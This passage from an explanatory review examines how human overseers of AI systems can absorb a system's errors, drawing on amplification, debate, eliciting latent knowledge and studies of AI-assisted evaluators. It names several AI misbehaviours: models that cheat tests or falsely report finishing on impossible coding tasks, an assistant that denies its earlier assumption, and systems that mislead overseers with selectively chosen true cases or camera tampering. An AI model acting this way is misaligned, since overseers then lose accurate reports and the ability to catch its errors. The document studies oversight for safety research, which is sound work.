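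These results are totals for each arrangement, so they don't show how often radiologists found a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. They also don't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks. They provide little evidence about what radiologists absorb from AI, because the trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, when most of the radiologists had presumably learned from human teachers and years of ordinary practice rather than from the software.

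The next generation of radiologists may learn from such software from the start, which could make double reading less useful. If two readers each miss a quarter of all cancers and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only about 6% of cancers. But if both trained on images in which the software had left unmarked a kind of tumour that makes up 10% of cancers, they may both miss at least that 10%, even if they read separately and never see the software's marks.

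## Proposals to raise overseers' understanding with the system's help

Radiologists who learn from their software mostly do so as a side effect of using it. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI would have people learn from AI systems on purpose, because someone who understands too little can't judge a system that surpasses her. These proposals make sense only if premise 4 is false, meaning that what overseers learn outweighs any errors they pick up from the system. The proposals differ in what overseers learn and in the safeguards meant to keep a mistaken or misleading system from corrupting that learning.

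### Amplification, debate and microscope AI

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Suppose a person can't work out alone whether a long program is safe to run. She splits the question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers into her own. Developers then train the assistant to produce in one step the answer she and the copies reached together. In the next round she has better assistants, so she can take on harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline of human judgement.

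The person receives answers to small questions, and the safeguard is that she can check the answers to the smallest ones herself. She needs the answers only while she works on the case, so this is more assistance than teaching, and most of the lasting learning happens in the assistant.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue against each other, and a person judges between them. The competition is meant to keep the systems honest, because if one makes a false claim, the other can win by attacking the weakest step in its argument. The dispute should then narrow until it depends on something the judge can easily verify.

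The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could solve any problem in a class called PSPACE, which probably includes many she could never solve alone. But *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that this analysis leaves out many important considerations, and its only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

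Microscope AI would let people learn from a model without conversing with it. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of the views of Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. People would train a model, examine its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. They would gain concepts, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero, and would still have them with the model switched off. The safeguard is that nobody asks the model to explain what it has learned, so it can't tailor an explanation to the listener.

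*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares microscope AI with ten other proposals, including several versions of amplification and debate. It assesses their competitiveness as well as their safety, since developers may not use a safe method that costs far more than an unsafe one. Cost is also why the most careful study of educating overseers concludes that education may not be enough.

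### Teaching people what the system knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor takes in a planned series of actions and video from a camera, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans that should lead to videos they like.

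Some plans might lead to a video of a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond. If the predictor forecasts that video correctly, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering, and in this sense it knows that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from this knowledge, such as whether the diamond is still there.

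An obvious approach, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, may not make it answer honestly in hard ones, because two very different reporters would do well in this training. One translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The other, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers as long as people are right. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores higher, because it repeats their mistakes. An overseer's errors can let a bad result through, and if developers use her verdicts as training data, the system may also learn to tell her what she wrongly believes.

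Christiano and colleagues first try having a person operate the vault and then say what happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws to exploit. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's answers would expose a reporter that just repeats the observer's beliefs, but not one that checks for all hundred flaws. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

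The next strategy is to improve what humans understand. People do this by reading, listening to arguments and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could greatly speed this up. Developers would train the assistants with methods such as amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, so the assistants do good science and explain the results as honestly as they can. After learning all she can from them, the operator runs the vault again and can think of tricks that were previously beyond her. A reporter that says what an untaught person would believe gets cases involving these tricks wrong, so training should eliminate it.

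Their counterexample has five steps:

1. The predictor gets its knowledge through gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its predictions. People extend their knowledge through changes that they understand.
2. Nothing guarantees that both processes acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. For some kinds of knowledge, gradient descent may be much cheaper.
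3. It may therefore take far more computing power to train assistants that can teach people everything the predictor knows than to train the predictor itself.
4. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than building the system without it, because otherwise developers have an economic incentive to take the risk.
5. On that budget, even the best-taught person lacks some of the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that says what she would believe passes all her tests, but if the system tampers with the camera in a way that depends on the missing knowledge, it will tell her that the diamond is safe.

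They illustrate the third step with protein folding. A program that explains why a protein takes its shape might cost much more to train than one that only predicts the shape. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published by ARC, the research centre where Christiano and Xu worked, adds that people could probably come to understand the missing facts with enough time or help from AI.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, and ARC says such situations may or may not come up in practice. They also allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The counterexample shows that educating overseers might not be enough, but it could still help a great deal.

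It also doesn't rely on premise 3. The assistants are honest and the operator adopts no false beliefs, but she still fails because they lacked the resources to teach her everything she needed to know. Christiano and colleagues represent her knowledge as a Bayes net, a diagram of possible facts and the probabilities that connect them, and in this strategy learning only improves it. They acknowledge that real learning is much more complex. If real overseers also pick up errors, or lose sound old habits as some Go players may have done, the strategy has another weakness besides the one they describe.

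Their third strategy, imitative generalisation, comes closer to this problem. A computer searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that would let her make the best predictions. This search might be as efficient as gradient descent. However, the picture that predicts best may not include familiar ideas such as "diamond". It might also keep the idea but change its meaning, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if she doesn't notice. The radiologist's idea of "healthy tissue" may have changed in this way.

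### Internals, explanations and habits

A person can learn from a model by reading concepts from its internals, by listening to its explanations, or by picking up habits from its answers. How protected she is depends on whether the model is merely mistaken or has a reason to influence her beliefs.

If the system is merely mistaken, habits are the most dangerous thing overseers can learn from it. In the experiments with invented tissue samples, people picked up the system's habits within a single session. A habit comes without reasons to examine, so an overseer needs an outside standard to find out that it is wrong.

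Explanations also pass on mistakes, but they give her something to test, like the proof that exposed the false rule about 27. Debate adds an opponent that looks for weak points and has a reason to expose lies, because doing so can win the debate. But the opponent can't expose errors it can't detect, so debate is less useful if both debaters are copies of one model, which may have the same blind spots.

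Reading a model's internals accurately reveals its mistakes along with its knowledge. Someone who inspects a model can avoid adopting those mistakes by treating what she finds only as a fact about the model. For example, she might discover that the mammography software gives little weight to a certain part of the image, and examine that part more carefully herself. She risks adopting the model's mistakes when she assumes that what it has learned is true of the world, and microscope AI requires her to assume this at some point.

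Her reading may also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues mention that a researcher looking for a neuron that represents a diamond might instead find one that represents a person's belief that there is a diamond. In a simple network, she could tell the two apart by how each relates to other neurons. In harder cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern in the network, and a search flexible enough to find that pattern can also return a false one. Researchers would then need a way to choose between several readings, which is much like the original problem of choosing between reporters.

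Suppose that training has given the model a reason to influence its overseers. For example, it might get higher ratings from people who believe that a certain kind of action is harmless. It could encourage this belief without saying anything false. If 5% of these actions cause harm, an overseer who examines 60 of them at random has less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm, so seeing none would be good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. But if the model chooses the 60 cases, it can pick real cases that are all harmless. The overseer's only mistake would be to treat them as a random sample. She would see the same thing whether harm was common or rare, so the cases are no better as evidence than the agreement of Goldman's blind follower.

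A model can teach selectively most easily through explanations, because it chooses what to include. Debate is a good remedy, since an opponent can bring up cases the first debater left out. It doesn't help if neither debater knows of those cases or if both benefit from leaving them out.

A model has less control over what people learn from its answers when someone else chooses the questions. If an overseer picks 60 actions at random and the model truthfully says which caused harm, the model can't leave out the three or so that did. To teach her a false pattern, it would have to give some wrong answers, and checking them against an outside standard could reveal that. Choosing cases at random protects her from being misled by a selection of true statements, but does little against a model that is honestly mistaken.

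Internals are probably the hardest to manipulate, because researchers decide where to look. Researchers could lose this advantage if developers keep changing a model until its internals look reassuring, since they may then look reassuring for the wrong reasons. They could also lose it if a network is so large that people need another AI system to summarise its internals, because they would be relying on explanations again.

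Christiano and colleagues discuss how people might protect themselves from influence that they can't recognise. In their example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement to show a woman, who decides five years later to devote her time to making paperclips. She can look back without noticing anything wrong. But before she saw the advertisement, she had no reason to prefer it to many others, and in almost all the futures in which she saw a different one, she would think that making all those paperclips was a bad idea, so her unusual conclusion is a sign that someone selected what she saw.

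Their version would need an AI system to predict what people would think in each of these futures, and they call it only their current best guess. An organisation could try something simpler with real overseers by giving several groups different but equally reasonable lessons and checking whether only one group started to accept a certain kind of result. This could reveal that someone had chosen one group's lessons to mislead it, but not a mistake common to all the lessons.

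### Errors that training hides from reviewers

Error overlap can rise even if overseers learn nothing from the system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on making the next generation of AI safe. They argue that this research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging it.

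Much of this research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success. One example is judging how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these tasks. Training agents on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers recognise, but it may not reduce the others and may even reward them. The remaining errors are then mostly of kinds that reviewers miss.

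Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 1,000 wrong. Half of the errors are of an obvious kind, which the reviewer recognises 90% of the time, and half are of a subtle kind, which she recognises 30% of the time. Training then reduces each kind of error by the percentage she recognises, and she reviews another 10,000 answers to similar questions.

| | Before training | After training |
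|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 500 | 50 |
| Subtle errors | 500 | 350 |
| Errors she recognises | 600 | 150 |
| Errors she misses | 400 | 250 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 37.5% |

The reviewer is as skilled as before, but her catch rate has fallen sharply. If she answers 10% of all questions wrongly before and after the training, *L*, the measure of error overlap, has risen from 4 to 6.25. The training has made the system more accurate mainly on cases where she was already likely to be right.

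The training still helped, since 250 errors now get past her instead of 400. But when agents write research reports, training can also turn obvious errors into subtle ones, for instance by teaching an agent to present a weak result more convincingly. If half of the 600 errors that training removed had instead become subtle, she would miss 460, more than the 400 she missed before training. Bowkis and colleagues warn that optimising for approval could make errors harder and harder to spot.

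This makes premise 3 harder to test. Suppose a company measures error overlap before and after its reviewers take a course from a model, while still training that model on the reviewers' feedback. Overlap could rise even if the course taught the reviewers nothing. The company could avoid this problem by testing the reviewers both times on similar outputs from the same version of the model, and by comparing them with reviewers who didn't take the course.

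The two effects could also reinforce each other. If reviewers learn from the model to accept a certain kind of error, they stop marking it down, and training no longer discourages it. The model may then make the error more often in the material that new reviewers learn from.

Another of the paper's arguments is a reason for overseers to learn more from the system. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may miss these because they don't expect them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden misbehaviour under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer who has worked with the agent for a long time may know to look for such mistakes.

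Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be wrong. AI agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers share biases too. Reviewers who had all learned from one system would presumably share more. According to the paper, debate and amplification don't yet solve this because they have no satisfactory way to combine the answers to parts of a question when the uncertainties about those parts are related.

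The paper reports no measurements of how often reviewers miss such errors, but it cites developers' tests of two models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These results show that AI systems sometimes appear to have succeeded when they have not, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

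### Replies from defenders

Defenders of amplification and debate can say that these methods only require an overseer to assess small claims, using abilities she had before she used the system, so she doesn't have to adopt its way of judging. If a debate comes down to whether a document contains a certain sentence, she can check the document herself. Premise 3 would then hardly matter, because she would rely on very little that she had learned from the system.

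This reply is good where disputes end in claims that anyone can check. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the smaller questions in safety research will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They accept, though, that splitting up a question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Someone who judges debates every day may also learn from them what a convincing argument looks like. Her live assistance would gradually become absorbed expertise that she brings to later debates.

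*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends oversight methods that use the different strengths of people and AI. Overseers then don't need all of the system's knowledge, as long as they keep the knowledge that only people have. This fits well with premise 2, and it suggests that overseers should be careful about learning from a system in areas where human judgment is still better.

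Christiano and colleagues still favour educating overseers in practice. If they had to make a powerful system safe with little preparation, they would push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human understanding, and would test reporters on deliberately tricky cases. They would also train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering, because there would be no reason for a reporter that merely repeats human beliefs to report tampering that people wouldn't report themselves.

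They also describe some other researchers' more optimistic view that developers need these methods only for systems whose work people can still break into understandable parts. Those systems could then help find a better solution before anyone builds systems that people can't follow. If so, the gap in the counterexample may never matter, although people would still have to judge whether the proposed solution was sound.

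Perhaps the best reply concerns premise 4. An overseer who refuses to learn from a system far ahead of her keeps her independence but may understand too little to benefit from that independence. By the earlier break-even rule, a large fall in her error rate can offset a large rise in *L*, so learning from the system is more likely to be worthwhile for overseers far below its level than for those close to it.

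None of these proposals establishes how much *L* actually rises, which is a question about people. *AI safety via debate* said in 2018 that it would take significant research to find out whether debate works with human judges, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* was still calling for studies with people seven years later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. The experts would supply the correct answers, and researchers could measure how much each method improves the novices' judgement.

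## Experiments with evaluators who are helped by AI

Amplification, debate and similar proposals rely on people judging better with an AI system's help, and researchers have begun to test whether people do. In most of these experiments, people answer questions with help from an AI system, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of the system alone and of people alone. If the system is usually right, an evaluator can score well by accepting all its answers, but an evaluator who does that won't catch any of its errors.

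### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions while talking with a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The instructions encouraged people to ask for the best arguments for and against each answer, and to search the story to check that the model's quotations were real. People who talked with the model did better than either the model or people working alone.

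Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts. On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy would produce the pattern in the transcripts, but the pattern doesn't prove that people used it. People probably asked more about hard questions, so longer conversations would go with wrong answers even if talking to the model helped.

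Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. If she guesses the rest, she gets about 55 right. A model gets 70 right, and it errs at the same rate on the questions she knows as on the ones she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, she gets 82 right. She catches 12 of the model's 30 errors without assessing any of its arguments.

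Now suppose a better model gets 95 right, and its five errors are all on questions she can't answer. She knows as much as before but catches none of the errors, so together they do no better than the model alone. If the errors had been spread evenly across the questions, she would have caught two. The strategy works only while the model makes mistakes on things that people know, and better models tend to stop making those mistakes first. Learning from the model could make this worse. If some of the 40 answers she thinks she knows were mistakes she had learned from it, she would repeat them.

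The strategy can't explain the gain on the stories, because nobody knew those answers beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories. People could check the model's quotations against the text, so some of them may really have been evaluating its claims.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with two-choice questions that few people can answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. All 192 participants talked with GPT-3.5, and half also read AI-generated arguments for both answers.

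GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. They presumably rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. People who also read arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

The main study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

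GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. People without the research guide were right 74% of the time and people with it 73%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer. These totals don't show how many errors people caught. Someone who kept 90% of GPT-4's right answers and corrected 26% of its wrong ones would score 74%, but so would someone who kept 80% and corrected 56%.

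The estimates that people gave along the way show that when GPT-4 was wrong, seeing its answer made them more confident in it, and researching the question made them more confident still. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research was of some use. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

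Some of this is reasonable. Suppose research exposes one in five of GPT-4's wrong answers and never counts against a right one. A person who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should end up about 79% confident, even if the answer is wrong. But for one in five wrong answers, she would find the contradiction and her confidence would fall to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 63%. In the experiment, this average rose. That supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, although GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions and these may have been unusually misleading.

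The research guides may have misled people, since a system that can't identify its own errors is unlikely to help others find them. Experts who looked at the guides for those 12 questions judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

### Showing the evidence or the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help let people catch errors. They study scalable oversight, which they call amplified oversight. Participants checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and specially trained raters supplied the correct verdicts. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and judged the sentence's accuracy.

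The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone were right on 75.1%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, so Jain and colleagues studied how to help people with those sentences by showing different groups different parts of its output.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
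|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the last column also shows how often people caught the fact-checker's errors. Reading the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict left people at least as accurate overall, but they caught only about 45% of its errors instead of 61.5%. Bridgers (2024) had warned in *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk on the project, that an overall gain could hide this kind of harm.

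Search results and quotations alone helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. People given this help still had to decide what the evidence meant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. But deference can't fully explain the harm from other kinds of help, because showing people only the fact-checker's verdict did not significantly reduce how often they caught its errors. The harm was clear only when the verdict came with reasons or a confidence score.

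Warnings and higher pay didn't solve the problem. The instructions told everyone that the fact-checker could be misleading. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues doubled people's hourly pay if they were accurate enough, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still caught fewer errors than those who worked alone.

Jain and colleagues had people judge only the sentences that the AI fact-checker was unsure about. They gave people search results and quotations, and combined the judgements of several people on each sentence. The combined system reached an accuracy of 91.3%, higher than either people or the fact-checker alone. This protects against errors that the AI is unsure about, but people never see the errors it makes confidently, however good they are at spotting them.

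### Fewer corrections on safety tasks

Fact-checkers can look things up, which isn't possible for many of the judgements that AI safety requires. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of whether people can detect deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people were shown the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

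Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts and having people answer the parts the model was unsure of. This helped on factual questions and long texts but not at all on deception. They suspect that the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Amplification would have the same problem, because people can answer every part correctly and still miss the deception if none of the parts is about it.

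In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI had lied, whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous instruction, and which of several factual claims were true. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasons, or worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had mostly filled in. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three people and compared it with the answers the same models gave on their own.

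| | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Claude | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Claude's suggested answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Both kinds of help barely changed overall accuracy but cut people's accuracy on the model's errors by about two-fifths. With Gemini's subtasks, people's error rate fell slightly, from 37.5% to 35.5%, while *L*, the measure of error overlap, rose from about 1.7 to 2.2. By the earlier break-even rule, their error rate would have had to fall to about 29% to make up for that rise. People's actual catch rates would be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because some questions had more than two possible answers.

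In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted the user's demographic group. The assistant gave an answer that made sense only for a man. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. Evaluators had to judge whether this reply was deceptive. The correct answer was yes, because the assistant was denying the assumption behind its earlier answer. All three people who worked alone recognised the deception, but two of the three who saw Claude's suggestions judged the reply honest, even though the suggestions included both verdicts with a reason for each.

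On the deception questions, when Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one. The suggestions appeared in random order with no sign of which one Claude preferred, so people couldn't simply have deferred to its preference. Claude may have written more convincing reasons for the answer it preferred, or people may have found that answer plausible for the same reasons Claude did.

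These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Different people worked under each condition, and Shi and colleagues' records don't establish that they were assigned at random. For some factual questions, Claude also had web search when it answered alone but not when it suggested answers. But the loss appeared with both models, and it was still 11 to 13 points when Shi and colleagues scored people individually and gave all eight sets of questions equal weight.

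Shi and colleagues' results also support premise 2. People working alone were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Claude's errors on seven of the eight sets, and their mistakes overlapped less with Claude's than Gemini's did. An organisation that replaced those people with Gemini because of its higher score would have caught fewer of Claude's errors.

### Two advisers who disagree

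In a debate, a second AI adviser can point out what the first got wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a set of experiments with 507 people. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was true half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser did not help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

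Debate therefore seems to protect people from an adviser who argues for a falsehood, but it is less clear whether debate would help them oversee a system that is usually right. If a model answered correctly 90% of the time when asked directly, a person who always accepted its answer would do far better than Carro and colleagues' judges, who scored 57.6%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than a leading model's own best answer.

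The copy of Claude assigned to defend the true statement might also argue badly if Claude believed the false one. Jain and colleagues included a simple form of debate, in which people saw the fact-checker's case for each verdict. This did not significantly reduce their catch rate, but it also did not help them when the fact-checker was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help. They had a lot to read and may have ignored most of it.

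### Evaluators who keep doing the job

Nearly all these results come from evaluators who had an AI's help while they were judging. Error overlap can rise within minutes of a person seeing a model's reasoning. None of these studies tested evaluators later, without the assistant, so they don't show whether the overlap lasts, as it did for a short time in the experiments with invented tissue samples.

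Carro and colleagues came closest to testing what people learn, by asking some judges about something the debate had not covered. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference was far from statistically significant. They also asked the questions straight after the debate, so they did not test whether any benefit lasted.

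Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Even experienced software developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Overseers with these habits closely examine fewer of an agent's errors, so they catch a smaller share of them. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train the agent on a tired overseer's approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

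The argument is plausible, but their paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it collects is indirect, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows how many of an agent's errors people caught before and after months of overseeing it.

Jain and colleagues' results point the other way. In a later round with the same pool of fact-checkers, people working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, although the less able checkers may also have dropped out. On the 280 hard sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Following a system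 that is often wrong about a task seems to reduce people's accuracy more as they get better at the task.

Some people in the later round had probably used the fact-checker before, but Jain and colleagues didn't report those people's results separately. To test premise 3, they could have these people work without help and compare them with people who had always worked alone, using sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. The sentences would have to be new to everyone, because someone can remember the fact-checker's verdict on one sentence without having learned to judge others as it does.

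## Ways to learn from a system and still check it

An organisation whose overseers learn from the system they check can do several things to keep them useful. The easiest is to have them judge each case before they see the system's answer.

### Judging first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people who judged criminal cases. Each person read three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and rated the chance that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. A made-up AI system agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group rated each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group saw the AI's rating first. The table gives the share of people who got the third case right.

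| | Own rating | When confirming or changing the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI's rating first | 37% | 34% |

People who judged first did much better, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change their own. At least 17 of the 49 who had been right changed their answer. The remaining difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the initial ratings of those who judged first were again more accurate. But after seeing the AI's ratings, only 31% of them correctly rated all three cases the AI had got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

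Few of these people just followed the AI. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 accepted its wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post about people who check AI graders, overstates the result by citing the study as evidence that this way of working usually leads to blind agreement. A hesitant overseer can still be useful if any departure from the system's answer leads to a further test, but much less so if her answer just replaces the system's.

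An organisation should therefore record the overseer's first judgement and have software compare it with the system's answer, so that the overseer can't quietly withdraw an objection. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which a person decides first, the AI offers a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles disagreements.

The drawback is that the overseer has to judge every case from scratch. According to the blog post, this is slow, and people grade inconsistently when answers are long and the criteria complex. It suggests that experts list the information a good answer must contain and that an AI then check the answers for each item. This saves reading time, but an overseer who learned from the system which facts matter may leave out the same facts the system does. Judging first has the same limit, because it keeps the answer on the screen from influencing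 her but doesn't correct what she learned from the system earlier.

### Lessons on where the system fails

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have worked on teaching people when to rely on an AI system. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) uses selected examples, and *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) uses rules in plain language. The radiologist might study a mammogram that the software wrongly passed, along with the biopsy result and a similar image that the software read correctly. She might also learn a rule, such as not to rely on the software when breast tissue is dense.

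A rule like this can help even if the overseer can't see the tumours herself. In the earlier example, an overseer learned from a system that gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and she missed 300 of those errors. Suppose the cases are mammograms, and half of the errors she missed are among the 800 images that show dense tissue. If she sends all 800 women for an ultrasound that reliably finds the tumours, she catches 150 more errors, and at most 650 of the scans are unnecessary. But the rule may make her less careful with other images. If she then missed 50 errors that she would otherwise have caught, she would lose a third of the gain.

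Both examples and rules require somebody to have already found the system's errors by checking it against an outside standard. Nobody could have taught Go players about KataGo's trouble with rings in 2021, but after 2022 a single lesson would probably have been enough. Rules also go out of date when developers update the system, and an overseer who keeps following an old one may send hundreds of women for unnecessary scans and miss new kinds of error.

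Researchers who evaluate such lessons should report overseers' accuracy separately for the cases the system gets wrong, because higher overall accuracy would not show that the lessons had worked.

### More than one teacher

An overseer who learns from two systems will sometimes see them disagree, which gives her a reason to look for an outside standard. Suppose that, of the 300 errors the taught overseer misses, 200 are mistakes she learned from the system and 100 are on cases she would find hard anyway. If a second teacher is right about 180 of the 200, it will contradict the first on those 180. If it makes the same mistake as the first on 150, it will contradict the first on only 50, and its agreement on the other 150 may make her more confident in those mistakes.

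In the experiment with moving dots, people took over an algorithm's consistent bias but not random errors of the same average size. This suggests that learning from two teachers with opposite biases could also work. If one tends to miss a certain kind of tumour and the other tends to see it where it is absent, their mistakes may look more like noise to a pupil, and she may absorb less of either. This is only an inference, since the participants worked with each algorithm separately and never had to reconcile two teachers.

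The choice of second teacher matters more than the number of teachers. More accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes, and two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness with rings. An organisation should compare systems' errors on cases with known answers before choosing a second one to teach its overseers. A less accurate system that makes different mistakes might be a better second teacher, and so might a human. Overseers could also learn from one system and check another, so that only mistakes the two systems share would be a problem.

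Learning from several teachers takes longer, and their contradictions help only if the pupil can resolve them. A beginner who hears two confident but incompatible explanations may believe the more fluent one.

### Hidden test errors

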